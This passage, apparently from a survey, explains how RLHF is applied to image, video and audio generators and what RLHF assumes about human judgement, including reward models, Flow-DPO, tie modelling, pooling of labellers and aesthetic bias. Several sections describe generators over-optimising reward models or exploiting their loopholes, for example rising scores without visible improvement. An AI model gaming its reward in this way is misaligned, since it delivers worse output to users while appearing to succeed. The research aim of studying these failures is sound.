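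Wallace and colleagues used the Pick-a-Pic comparisons to train SDXL, a larger successor to the first Stable Diffusion models, and people preferred the result to the original. Later researchers have mostly measured their improvements with reward models. *Diffusion-SDPO* adds a safeguard against the growing error. On Pick-a-Pic's test prompts, SDXL's average ImageReward score rose from 0.74 before training to 0.88 with the safeguard, while its PickScore rose only from 22.4 to 22.6. With SDXL, the method in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) scored higher than the original Diffusion-DPO on PickScore, ImageReward and the second Human Preference Score. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) compares Diffusion-DPO with several successors on 424 Pick-a-Pic prompts and reports the highest rewards for its own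 two methods.

PickScore and these generators were all trained on Pick-a-Pic comparisons. A higher PickScore therefore shows that a generator matches the preferences in that dataset, including any quirks, but it is weaker evidence that other people would like its pictures more.

Some evidence suggests that generating new images during training is worth the computing power. Liu and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, reward weighting and a version of DPO for flow models. Flow-GRPO performed much better, even when the other methods could also train on new images. DPO remains attractive to anyone who has a set of comparisons and little computing power.

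### Qwen-Image-2.0

The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Qwen, May 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team trains a large commercial model that generates images from text and edits existing ones. The training stages follow the same order as InstructGPT's: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning on carefully selected examples, and RLHF.

The team trained separate reward models on separate sets of human preferences. Three of them score new pictures:

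- **Aesthetics:** composition, lighting, texture and overall artistic effect.
- **Match with the prompt:** whether the picture leaves out, misreads or contradicts anything the user asked for.
- **Portraits:** plausible anatomy, facial proportions, skin and hair.

The other two assign scores to edits. One checks whether the model made the requested change, and the other checks whether it left the rest of the picture alone. An editing model needs both because it could satisfy the first by redrawing the whole picture and the second by changing nothing.

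Separate reward models can score beauty and accuracy individually, which a single overall comparison can't do, but someone still has to decide how much each score counts. Qwen puts all the scores on a similar scale and changes their weights during training so that the policy doesn't over-optimise one of them. The report doesn't give the weights or the rule for changing them. The weights determine how much beauty the model will trade for accuracy, so the developers, instead of the labellers, are judging what users want.

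The training algorithm is an adapted form of GRPO that is unusual mainly in how it uses classifier-free guidance. In this standard technique, the generator runs its network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference so that pictures follow the prompt more closely. Some earlier methods used guidance both to make the training images and to update the network, while others didn't use it at all. Qwen uses guidance to make the images, so that the reward models score pictures of realistic quality, but leaves the run without the prompt out of the update to save computation.

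This choice risks degrading the images. Black and colleagues found that image quality fell quickly after the first round unless they also used guidance in the updates, probably because training upset the balance between the two runs. They tested this with reward weighting on a much older generator, so the result may not apply to GRPO on a flow model, and Qwen published no comparison that would show whether it does.

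Before the image generator runs, a 9-billion-parameter language model rewrites short requests into detailed prompts. The team trained this model with GRPO too. During training, it generates several rewrites, the frozen image generator produces an image from each one, and the reward combines a vision-language model's evaluation of the images with fixed rules about the text.

The report describes the gains from RLHF only in words and sample pictures, citing better texture and realism in new images and better texture and consistency in edits. The RLHF-trained version looks more refined in the side-by-side examples, but the team chose those examples. Qwen-Image-2.0 scored 1168 on Arena's public ranking in April 2026, ninth in the world and first among Chinese models. That score is for the complete system, including its new architecture, data and fine-tuning. The team would have had to enter the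 pre-RLHF version as well to measure how much RLHF contributed.

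## Video, and video with sound

A video can fail even if every frame looks good. For example, a horse may glide across a field without moving its legs. Generating a video also takes far more computation than generating a picture. A five-second clip has about 120 frames, and the generator removes noise from all of them together. To reduce the computation, the generator works on a compressed version of the video, and a separate network, the decoder, turns the result into frames. Reward models usually need those frames as input, so each score requires both a long generation and a decoding.

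### Three questions about each pair

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, describe work at Kuaishou, the Chinese company behind the video generator Kling. The two lead authors also developed Flow-GRPO. The team used 12 generators to make 108,000 videos from 16,000 prompts, then combined the videos into 182,000 pairs. Labellers compared each pair on three criteria:

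- **Visual quality:** everything a still frame can show, such as sharpness, detail and plausible anatomy.
- **Motion:** whether movement is smooth, obeys physical laws and is clearly visible.
- **Match with the prompt:** whether the subject, actions, setting, style and camera movement are the ones requested.

Three people judged each pair of videos and could declare a tie on any criterion. A reviewer settled disagreements. These labels show which criteria a video won on, whereas Pick-a-Pic records only a single overall choice.

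The two videos in a pair always came from different generators, a weakness that the HPSv3++ team later avoided in its image pairs.

Liu and colleagues collected new labels because the existing ones covered short, low-resolution clips from older generators. VideoScore, a reward model trained on such clips, picked the preferred video in 72% of pairs, excluding ties, on a benchmark of mostly older generators. On newer generators its accuracy was 50%, the same as chance. The team's own reward model, VideoReward, reached 73% on the older benchmark and 74% on the newer generators. For the older videos, the team used only VideoReward's score for how well a video matched the prompt, because the videos' visual quality and motion were too different from the model's training data.

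The labellers also gave every video a score from 1 to 5 on each criterion, so the team could compare the two kinds of label. They trained reward models on increasing shares of the data, and at every size the Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons was more accurate than the one trained on scores. People who give two videos the same score can often still say which is better, and only a comparison records that preference. On the benchmark of newer generators, the advantage in accuracy was large for motion (73.5% against 65.6%) and tiny for the match with the prompt (71.6% against 71.0%).

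These tests were themselves comparisons, which probably favours a model trained on comparisons. Scores may also work better when a team spends more effort on defining the scale, as Alibaba did for Z-Reward.

### Counting ties

Labellers often saw no difference between two videos, especially in motion. The plain Bradley-Terry model has no place for a tie. Christiano and colleagues counted one as half a vote for each side, whereas Liu and colleagues used an extension of the model with a third outcome:

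P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + θ exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + θ exp(r_A − r_B))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A preferred) − P(B preferred)

With θ = 1, ties never happen and the formula is the ordinary one. The team set θ to 5. If two videos have equal scores, each wins with probability 1/6, and they tie with probability 2/3. If A's score is 3 higher, A wins 80% of the time, B wins 1% and they tie 19%. The ordinary formula would give A 95%.

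The model now learns from tie labels. The penalty for a tie label is −ln(2/3), or about 0.41, when the two scores are equal and about 1.66 when they differ by 3, so training pulls the scores together. The plain model often gave clearly different scores to pairs of videos that people considered equal. A generator trained on those scores would learn to favor one video in the pair for no good reason.

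The model with ties was more accurate than the plain model in tests that included tied pairs, and about equally accurate when the team left those pairs out. In the tests with ties, a program treats any gap in scores below a threshold as a tie, and uses the threshold that gives the best accuracy. On motion, the plain model reached 59% and the model with ties 65%. Random scores also reach 59%, apparently because that share of the pairs are ties. On visual quality, the plain model reached 52% and the model with ties 61%. The team didn't compare the new model with the half-vote method of 2017, which also pulls the scores of tied outputs together.

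### Hiding the prompt from the visual score

VideoReward is a version of Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model that processes a video and a text as one sequence of tokens. Developers usually calculate all the scores from the last token, after the network has processed both the video and the prompt. Liu and colleagues found that this method could give the same video different visual-quality scores when the prompt changed.

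In this kind of network, a token can use information only from the tokens before it. The team therefore placed two special tokens, one for scoring visual quality and one for scoring motion, between the video and the prompt, so that these scores can't depend on the prompt. A third token, for scoring how well the video matches the prompt, comes after the prompt.

This changed accuracy very little, raising it from 72.4% to 74.7% on motion and lowering it from 76.3% to 75.7% on visual quality. The main gain is that a developer can adjust the weight of one criterion without accidentally changing another.

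A drawback of the separation is that the visual score can't take the prompt into account. If someone asks for a blurry home video from the 1980s, the score will probably penalise the blur. VideoReward's instructions also call for a low motion score if the video is largely static, even if the prompt describes a still lake. The model processes only two frames per second, so it may miss a finger that disappears for a fifth of a second.

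### Flow-DPO and the weight at each noise level

To train a generator, Liu and colleagues adapted Diffusion-DPO to rectified flow. Diffusion-DPO compares errors in estimating the noise, but a rectified-flow network predicts a direction between picture and noise. The two squared errors are related by

noise error = (1 − t)² × direction error

where t runs from 0 for a finished video to 1 for pure noise. Let u be the policy's squared error in predicting the direction, minus the reference model's error on the same noisy video. The formula for the labeller's choice becomes

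P = 1 / (1 + exp(k (1 − t)² × (u_chosen − u_rejected)))

In DPO, k sets the strength of the KL penalty, so the factor (1 − t)² makes that penalty depend on the noise level. The penalty is a quarter of its full strength at t = 0.5 and a hundredth at t = 0.9. Predicting a choice with the same confidence therefore takes an error gap 100 times as large at t = 0.9 as at t = 0. As a result, the policy can move far from the reference model at high noise levels, where a generator determines the overall content of a video.

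The team also tried a constant penalty, without the factor. This no longer follows exactly from the derivation, but it worked much better. The table shows how often VideoReward scored a trained model's video above the original model's, on prompts from the public collection VideoGen-Eval. The last column is the total score on VBench, a separate automatic benchmark.

| Model | Visual quality | Motion | Match with the prompt | VBench |
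|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 50% | 50% | 50% | 83.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61% | 76% | 46% | 82.3 |
| Reward weighting | 59% | 70% | 48% | 82.3 |
| Flow-DPO, varying penalty | 88% | 91% | 28% | 80.9 |
| Flow-DPO, constant penalty | 91% | 81% | 68% | 83.4 |

With the varying penalty, the generator learned to make attractive videos that didn't match their prompts, and its VBench score fell. The total reward was the average of the three scores, so a large gain in appearance could offset a loss in accuracy. When the team trained only on how well videos matched their prompts, the varying penalty also improved the match, but less than the constant penalty did. Liu and colleagues suggest that the varying penalty makes training uneven because one network handles every noise level.

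Another of their experiments shows the same trade-off more directly. They left the generator unchanged and, at each denoising step, shifted the video in the direction that raised a weighted sum of the scores. A user can choose the weights for each video. With the weight split equally between visual quality and motion, and none on the prompt, the win rates were 86% for visual quality, 93% for motion and 27% for the prompt. The generator trained with the varying penalty had almost the same win rates, even though its reward included the prompt score.

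The win rates in the table are limited as evidence because VideoReward both relabelled all the training pairs for Flow-DPO and graded the results. People preferred the videos from Flow-DPO with a constant penalty to the original generator's, but the ranking against supervised fine-tuning and reward weighting depends on VideoReward's scores. Relabelling also means that this version of DPO needs a reward model, which standard DPO does not.

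Even with the constant penalty, training for too long badly damaged the videos, so the team trained only small matrices added to the network's layers. They also warn that VideoReward can give high scores to videos that people consider clearly worse, which they blame on loopholes that its gradient exposes. But Flow-DPO never follows that gradient, and the version with the varying penalty still went wrong.

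### ByteDance's two approaches

The Chinese company ByteDance released Seedance 1.0, a commercial video generator, in June 2025. Labellers picked the best and worst of several videos on one criterion, and the best also had to be at least as good as the worst on every other criterion (*Seedance 1.0*, 2025). This gives clean training examples, but it leaves out cases where one video is prettier and the other more accurate, which would show how people weigh looks against accuracy.

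The team trained three reward models. The first, a vision-language model, scores videos on whether they match the prompt and whether objects keep their structure. The second scores motion. The third scores beauty from selected frames, since the team thought these frames mostly determine a video's beauty.

ByteDance trained Seedance by direct reward maximisation, the approach of ReFL and AlignProp, on a combination of the three scores. The team compared this with DPO, PPO and GRPO and found it the most efficient and effective, but gave no figures. Liu and colleagues hadn't tried it because, without special engineering, a vision-language reward model and a large decoder needed more memory than existing hardware setups had. ByteDance did a lot of that engineering, including temporarily moving data from the graphics processors to ordinary memory. Part of the disagreement over the best algorithm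 may therefore be due to differences in what each team could run.

ByteDance also alternated between training the generator and training the reward models over several rounds, which it found more stable and easier to control than updating the reward models continuously. Ziegler and colleagues had proposed working in batches for similar reasons. The labelled videos came from different stages of Seedance's development, so the reward models' training data reflected changes in its output. The published curves show all the rewards rising steadily, but rewards would also rise during over-optimisation.

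The base model makes small videos, and a second model enlarges them to high definition. ByteDance trained this second model with RLHF too, after speeding it up to run in very few steps. In June 2025, Seedance ranked first for both text-to-video and image-to-video on the public leaderboards of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On the text-to-video leaderboard it was 61 points ahead of Google's Veo 3, which corresponds to winning about 59% of votes between the two. How much of that lead came from RLHF is unknown.

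In *ContentV*, another ByteDance group (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used far fewer resources, turning the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large into a video generator in about four weeks on 256 processors. They also maximised the reward directly, but collected no new human judgements.

They first used VideoReward, which other groups usually call VideoAlign. Its score rose steadily during training, but the videos looked no better. The team concluded that the reward model put too much weight on following the prompt literally. Kuaishou's experiment had the opposite problem, with the generator neglecting the prompt. The same reward model can evidently fail in different ways depending on the generator and the training method.

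Lin and colleagues replaced it with MPS, a model of people's preferences about images. They generated 29 frames instead of 125 to save time, and decoded only the first frame to save memory. They could decode the first frame alone because their decoder makes each frame depend only on earlier ones. They also dropped the KL penalty, since comparing the policy with a reference model would have needed more computation.

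MPS therefore scored a single picture and could not detect bad motion. If training had damaged the movement in later frames, neither the reward nor a penalty would have corrected it. The motion apparently survived, because VideoAlign's scores rose on all three criteria, and VideoAlign rated the new videos' visual quality above the previous version's 89% of the time. The generator hadn't trained on VideoAlign's scores in this final run, so they are a more independent check than the scores in Kuaishou's table. But the team had just seen VideoAlign's scores rise without any visible improvement.

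### Rewards for sound

Google had already applied RLHF to sound in 2024 with MusicRL, which further trained the music generator MusicLM. MusicLM generates music as a sequence of audio tokens, so the researchers could use much the same method as for language. They trained a reward model on 300,000 comparisons from the generator's users.

When a generator makes picture and sound together, one can be good while the other is bad. In *OmniNFT*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with the open generator LTX-2. They made eight clips for each of 175 prompts and scored picture and sound separately, relative to the other clips for the same prompt. In nearly half the clips, either the picture or the sound was better than average and the other was worse.

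Suppose a clip scores −0.4 for its picture and 0.3 for its sound. The sum is −0.1, so training on it would discourage both, including the good sound. LTX-2 has one stream of layers for the picture and another for the sound, with connections between them. OmniNFT trains the picture stream on the picture scores and the sound stream on the sound scores. It trains both streams on scores for how well the picture and sound fit together.

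OmniNFT gets all its rewards from existing models. VideoAlign and HPSv3 score the picture, while others score the sound's quality, its match with the text and its timing. After training, VideoAlign's visual-quality score rose from 2.04 to 3.33 and the measured timing error fell by about half, but both measures had also supplied rewards. Two measures of how well the video matches the text, which were not used as rewards, fell slightly. A separate measure of how well the sound suits the picture improved from 0.232 to 0.262.

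### Eight rewards in Kandinsky 6.0

Kandinsky Lab adapted this method for an open generator that makes five-second clips with sound, including speech. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026), published in October, lists eight rewards and their weights.

| Reward | What it judges | Weight | Trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | Human preferences about images | 1.5 | Picture |
| VideoAlign | Human preferences about videos | 1.0 | Picture |
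| Audiobox Aesthetics | Sound quality | 0.5 | Sound |
| CLAP | Match between sound and text | 1.0 | Sound |
| Whisper | Whether the speech contains the requested words | 0.5 | Sound |
| AV-desync | Timing of sound and picture | 0.5 | Both |
| AV-align | Alignment of sound and picture | 0.75 | Both |
| Lip-sync score | Match between lips and speech | 1.5 | Both |

The two models of human preferences have just under half the total weight in the reward for the picture. In the reward for sound, Audiobox Aesthetics, which Meta trained on people's ratings, has about a tenth of the weight. Most of the rest goes to checks with a fairly definite answer, such as whether the requested words were spoken, so the sound reward is closer to the verifiable rewards used for reasoning in language models than to a model of human preferences.

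A generator could earn a high lip-sync score with lips that perfectly match meaningless babble. To discourage this, the program multiplies the score by a factor based on a transcript from Whisper, a speech-recognition model. The factor ranges from 1 when Whisper transcribes every requested word correctly down to 0.5 when it transcribes none of them correctly.

For each prompt, the generator makes ten clips, and the program subtracts the group's average score from each clip's score, as in GRPO. It then divides by the spread of scores across the whole batch instead of the group, and never by less than 0.1, so tiny differences stay small. For example, if four clips score 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, their adjusted scores are at most 0.15 from zero, compared with up to 1.34 under ordinary GRPO.

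The training step itself doesn't need random denoising. The program takes a finished clip, adds noise to it, and has the network predict the clean version. It also converts the clip's combined score into a number s between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is average for the prompt. Leaving aside a rescaling of the errors, the prediction that minimises the main penalty is

new prediction = old prediction + (2s − 1) × (clip − old prediction)

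Suppose the old network predicts 0.50 for some value and the clip has 0.60. If s is 0.9, the target is 0.58, which is closer to the clip, and if s is 0.2, the target is 0.44, which is further away. An average clip leaves the prediction unchanged. Reward weighting cannot push the prediction away from a clip in this way.

A KL term also keeps predictions close to those of the supervised model, but its weight is only 0.0001. The developers trained less than 1% as many parameters as the large model contains, which probably limits drift as well. They kept the version with the highest average reward over five rounds of training. Averaging avoids choosing a version because of one lucky round, but it protects less against over-optimisation than inspecting the output, which Black and colleagues did.

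When the developers asked people to compare results on prompts with speech, people preferred the synchrony of the version trained with reinforcement learning in 41% of comparisons and that of the supervised version in 17%, with ties in the rest. Visual quality and motion improved on general prompts. The word error rate in the large model's speech fell from 23.5% to 12.4%. Whisper, which measured this rate, had supplied part of the reward, but the error rate also fell on a standard set of test sentences, from 25.1% to 18.0%.

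This is better evidence than a rise in the rewards alone. But all eight rewards were used together, so it doesn't show whether the models of human preferences helped or whether most of the improvement came from the automatic checks.

### How much of the feedback is new

Kuaishou's team collected 182,000 labelled pairs for its reward model. ByteDance collected its own judgements for Seedance 1.0 but didn't say how many. ContentV and OmniNFT used no judgements of their own, and *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* describes no new human comparisons for its rewards. The model's reinforcement learning used the captions from 2,984 clips. After that, people only evaluated the finished model, making roughly 200 or more comparisons for each criterion.

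Borrowing a reward model saves a great deal of labelling and makes RLHF possible for small teams. But the judgements it was trained on become outdated as generators improve. The newest generator in VideoReward's training data dates from September 2024, two years before Kandinsky 6.0. VideoScore's fall from 72% to 50% on newer videos shows how badly an old reward model can do, though Kandinsky's human evaluation suggests that its mixture of rewards was still useful. Borrowing also spreads mistakes, since any preference that VideoAlign learned by accident can now affect several generators and the tests that compare them.

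Some researchers are replacing human labels with AI judgements. In *FIRM-Video*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had AI models produce 88,044 new judgements of 29,348 videos, most of them from existing collections of human preferences. To judge how well a video matches its prompt, a language model writes a weighted checklist of questions and a vision-language model answers them. To judge physical plausibility, one model first lists the objects and actions in the video without access to the prompt, so that it doesn't look only for what the prompt mentions. Other models then write questions about those objects and actions and check the video for physical violations.

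This is too slow to repeat for every video, so a smaller model learns to produce the explanations and scores directly. Unlike VideoReward, it receives the prompt when it judges visual quality, so that it can distinguish a deliberate style from a defect.

The team used human judgements only to test the model. Experts gave 750 scores to 250 videos, and the trained model was off by 0.78 points on average on a five-point scale. The same model before training was off by 1.33, and OpenAI's GPT-5 by 1.08. GPT-5 was slightly better than the trained model at judging how well a video matched its prompt, but much worse at judging physical plausibility, where it was off by 1.66 points. Using the trained model to choose the best of eight videos improved results on VBench for three generators. The team hasn't yet trained a generator on the model's scores, which would exploit its mistakes far more than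 choosing among eight videos does.

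## What the versions assume about human judgement

Developers have changed the outputs, networks and training algorithms of RLHF many times, but their assumptions about human judgement have stayed much the same. They assume that people can recognise good output, that one hidden score per output explains people's choices, that choices by different people can be combined, and that the people who make those choices can represent everyone else.

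The table shows who made these judgements. The last column gives agreement corrected for chance, where 0% is what random choices would produce and 100% is perfect agreement. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Case | Who judged | What they were asked | Amount | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017: robots and games | Mostly contractors | Which of two short clips is better | 700 comparisons per robot task, 5,500 per game | – | – |
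| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019: summaries | Freelancers | Which of four summaries is best | 60,000 choices | Two labellers, 46% (Reddit) | 28% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020: summaries | About 80 contractors | Which of two summaries is better | About 65,000 comparisons | Labeller and researcher, 77% | 54% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022: instructions | About 40 contractors | To rank four to nine answers | 33,207 rankings | Two labellers, 73% | 46% |
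| Xu and colleagues, 2023: images | Hired labellers | To rate images, then rank them | 136,892 comparisons | Two labellers, 65% | 31% |
| Kirstain and colleagues, 2023: images | 4,375 users of a web app | Which of two images for their own prompt they prefer | 583,747 comparisons | Outsiders guessing the user's choice, 68% | – |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025: video | Professional labellers | Which of two videos is better, on three criteria | 182,000 pairs | – | – |

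Agreement was highest where researchers had worked closely with labellers on a narrow task, and lower for pictures. Agreement shows only that people share a standard, which can still be wrong. The labellers in 2019 may have agreed partly because they took the same shortcut of choosing whichever summary copied from the source.

### Recognising good output

There is a strong case for having people judge a robot's backflip instead of specifying or demonstrating one. The case is even stronger for pictures, since few people could paint what they ask for. It is weaker for text, because InstructGPT's labellers could write good answers themselves.

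Judging an output can be easier than demonstrating a good one, but the judgement can still be wrong. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) separate problems that better practice could fix from those that would remain in any version of RLHF. They count carelessness among the fixable problems. Labellers paid per example have a reason to hurry, and some knowledge workers now hand their work to chatbots.

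"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" counts tasks that people can't judge well among the fundamental limitations. In one experiment it cites, people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries. In another, people overlooked security holes in code written with an AI assistant. Labellers who can't see an error may prefer a confident answer that contains it to a hesitant one that doesn't, and training then rewards the confidence.

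People judging the quality of an image may be swayed by how attractive its subject is, even though everything in the image is visible. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but half were real photographs. The researchers compared only the real ones with each other, assuming these were equally faithful. People tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher, even when the instructions asked only about "image fidelity/quality", and the tendency was stronger when they asked about aesthetic preference.

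In 2023 Casper and colleagues wrote that there was no public research on how the wording of instructions affects feedback, so this result is useful, though the sample is small. Another limitation is that participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, and some may have adjusted their ratings to match their rankings.

The assumption changed little as the method moved from robots to text to pictures. Developers now rely on it less where a program can check the result, for example by running code, counting giraffes or transcribing speech. They still need people, or models trained on people's judgements, for everything else.

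### One score per output

For the games and robots, a clip's hidden score was the sum of the rewards at each step. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people use a different measure to judge clips. Knox and his co-author Peter Stone had based their 2008 Tetris program on the idea that a person who judges a move has already considered its consequences, and the 2022 paper expresses a similar idea as a formula.

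Suppose every step costs 1 point until a walker reaches its goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal, and another shows two steps away from it. Both sums are −2, so the usual formula gives each clip a 50% chance of being chosen, though most people would surely choose the first. Knox and colleagues replace the sum with regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible play. When actions have predictable results, it is

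regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)]

where V is the total reward that perfect play would still earn from that position. If the goal is ten steps away at the start, V(start) is −10. Two steps towards it leave V(end) at −8, so the regret is −10 − (−2 − 8), or 0. Two steps away leave V(end) at −12, so the regret is −10 − (−2 − 12), or 4. With this difference of 4 in place of the score gap, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the first clip a 98% chance.

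To compare the two formulas, the team taught 50 people a game in which a delivery van earns and loses money as it crosses a grid, and collected 1,812 judgements of pairs of clips. The regret formula predicted these judgements better than summed reward did, but left a lot unexplained. It typically gave the choices people made a probability of 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing (average penalties of 0.57, 0.62 and 0.69). The participants knew the exact rewards, which ordinary labellers don't.

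With about 180 judgements or more, rewards fitted with either formula led to near-optimal driving. With roughly 20 to 90, the regret formula succeeded more often. But the team had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward formula, and without them that formula did worse than random driving.

Comparing clips by their summed reward can leave the goal undetermined. If a walker loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, adding 2 to the reward for every step makes it earn 1 point per step instead. The difference in total reward between two clips of equal length stays the same, so both reward functions fit the human comparisons equally well. But under the new one, the walker does best by never reaching the goal. Christiano's team avoided this problem by making every attempt at a task last equally long.

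The two formulas agree when people compare complete answers to the same prompt. Both answers have the same starting point and no reward can follow them, so the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. Developers of text and image models therefore avoided the problem by asking people to judge whole outputs. The problem remains in robotics, where labellers often judge clips. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge clips by regret but developers fit a sum of rewards. The fitted number then measures how much worse an action is than the best available one, rather than its reward.

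Human judgements also depart from a single score in ways that affect all the cases. The plain Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow for ties, and Liu and colleagues improved their video reward model by adding them. The Bradley-Terry model also treats mistakes as independent, but Casper and colleagues point out that labellers can make the same mistake, which more labels won't average out.

The biggest change came with pictures and video, where developers began asking labellers about several qualities separately. They still combine the scores into one number for training, so a gain in looks can hide a loss in accuracy. Developers therefore no longer assume that a single score underlies labellers' choices, but their formula still assumes that one score can represent overall quality.

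### Pooling the labellers

Suppose 60% of labellers slightly prefer answer A to answer B, and 40% strongly prefer B. If everyone always picks their favourite, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model scores it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The gap would be the same if every labeller leaned mildly towards A and picked it 60% of the time. But if A is worth 1 more than B to each person in the majority, and B is worth 10 more than A to each person in the minority, then B is better on average by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1, or 3.4. The comparisons don't show this because they record only which answer each person picked, not how strongly they preferred it.

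Comparisons can reflect some of the strength of people's preferences if their choices are partly random. If each person chooses with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, members of the majority pick A only 73% of the time, while members of the minority almost never do. A then wins only 44% of comparisons, and B scores higher by 0.25. But raising the minority's stake from 10 to 100 would barely change this result, because its members already choose B nearly every time.

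Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what pooling computes in general. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the labeller is. They proved that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the fitted scores rank outputs by their Borda count, which comes from an old voting rule:

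Borda count of a = average over all outputs b of P(a preferred to b)

An output that wins more often must have a higher score, because fitting adjusts the scores until each output's predicted wins match its actual wins, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite.

Adding a third answer, C, can make the fitted model score B above A, even if nobody changes their mind about those two. Suppose the majority ranks the answers A, B, C and the minority ranks them B, C, A, and everyone again picks the one they prefer from each pair. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is 70%. The fitted model now scores B about 0.31 above A.

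The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developers include. Labellers can also gain by lying. If the majority pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would rank first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that pooling ranks outputs by their average value if people's departures from that average are independent and follow the same pattern for every output. This condition is plausible when disagreement is mostly noise, but it fails when a few people have much more at stake. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well-off and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. No method can always recover the average from comparisons alone. The average also isn't obviously the right target, since it gives the most influence to people with the most extreme feelings.

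Their remedy is to give each output a range of scores, described in one version by a mean μ and a spread σ:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point, and Thurstone's 1927 model used it in much the same way. If output A's mean score is 1 higher than output B's, A has a 92% chance of being preferred when both scores have a spread (standard deviation) of 0.5, but only a 64% chance when both have a spread of 2. Outputs with conflicting labels have a large spread.

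The researchers tested this on Anthropic's public comparisons, half of which judge helpfulness and half harmlessness. They used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of the prompts. With another version of the new method, which gives each possible score a probability, the figure was 32%, but it fell to 13% when the researchers used a cautious score near the bottom of each answer's range. The cautious score was about as good as the ordinary model at judging helpfulness (66% against 68%). The researchers didn't train a chatbot on these scores, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain would remain after training.

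Developers of image reward models have often filtered out disagreement between labellers. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that HPSv3's labellers had to reach 80% agreement with professional artists to qualify, and that the model was trained only on pairs on which the labellers agreed with over 95% confidence. This makes the labels more consistent, but it discards the choices of people with unusual taste.

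A personal reward model for each user would avoid pooling users' choices, and *Personalize at Test Time* tries this with Pick-a-Pic's most active users. The average user in that dataset made only about 130 comparisons, so a personal model still has to learn a good deal from other people's choices.

### Whose taste the scores reflect

The choice of labellers hardly matters for a walking robot, but it matters more for a chatbot. Casper and colleagues cite studies that found ChatGPT models more politically biased after RLHF. The cause is unclear, but OpenAI had selected labellers partly for their agreement with its researchers. Anthropic reported that 68% of its labellers were white. Judgements of pictures depend heavily on taste, and several recent studies have examined whose taste the scores reflect.

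*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traced the origins of the LAION aesthetics predictor, a version of which supplied DDPO's aesthetic reward. About 60% of the predictor's training images came from an English-language photography contest site. Most of the rest came from a project in which 294 AI enthusiasts rated generated images, and 50 of those people gave 87% of the ratings. Another 18 volunteers rated pictures containing logos. The founder of LAION, the non-profit behind the predictor, gave the three datasets equal weight because the results suited his own taste.

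Taylor and colleagues then scored well-known collections with the predictor. Of 214 paintings by Edouard Cortès, who painted realistic street scenes, 208 reached 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. Only 1 of 762 paintings by Picasso reached it, as did none of 4,968 abstract paintings and none of the Islamic, Egyptian or African works from New York's Metropolitan Museum. Many of the museum images are photographs of objects, which the predictor scores lower than paintings, so culture may explain only part of the gap.

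Reward models trained on comparisons have their own biases. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), which studies how generators fill in missing parts of pictures, found that HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright, detailed and vivid images, while PickScore gives higher scores to dim, simple and muted ones. Combining several reward models seemed to reduce these biases.

Mannering and colleagues used an editing network to vary 40 features of faces one at a time, then measured how closely each model's score followed each change. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of the five preference models. Attractiveness wasn't among the five strongest features for CLIP, from which several of these models started, so they probably learned the preference from the comparisons. ImageReward was the exception, and its labelling instructions emphasised personal taste the least.

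Guo and colleagues tested reward models on requests for unconventional pictures, such as ones with harsh lighting or clashing colours. Each model scored two images, one made from the unconventional prompt and one from an ordinary version of it. The researchers checked whether the model gave the higher score to the image that better fitted the unconventional prompt. A language model had judged which image fitted better, and its judgements agreed closely with people's.

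| Reward model | Correlation of score with attractiveness | Correct choice for unconventional prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 76% |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 85% |
| MPS | 0.49 | 71% |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 57% |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 38% |

CLIP, without any preference training, chose correctly 91% of the time. HPSv3 did worst, although it is the newest of these models and predicts ordinary human comparisons well. So a model that better predicts what most people like can be worse at recognising what a particular person asked for.

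The preferences a reward model has learned also affect the images generated with it. One method leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts its starting noise to raise the reward model's score. When Mannering and colleagues did this with HPSv2.1 and the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the average attractiveness of one generator's faces, as estimated by another network, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

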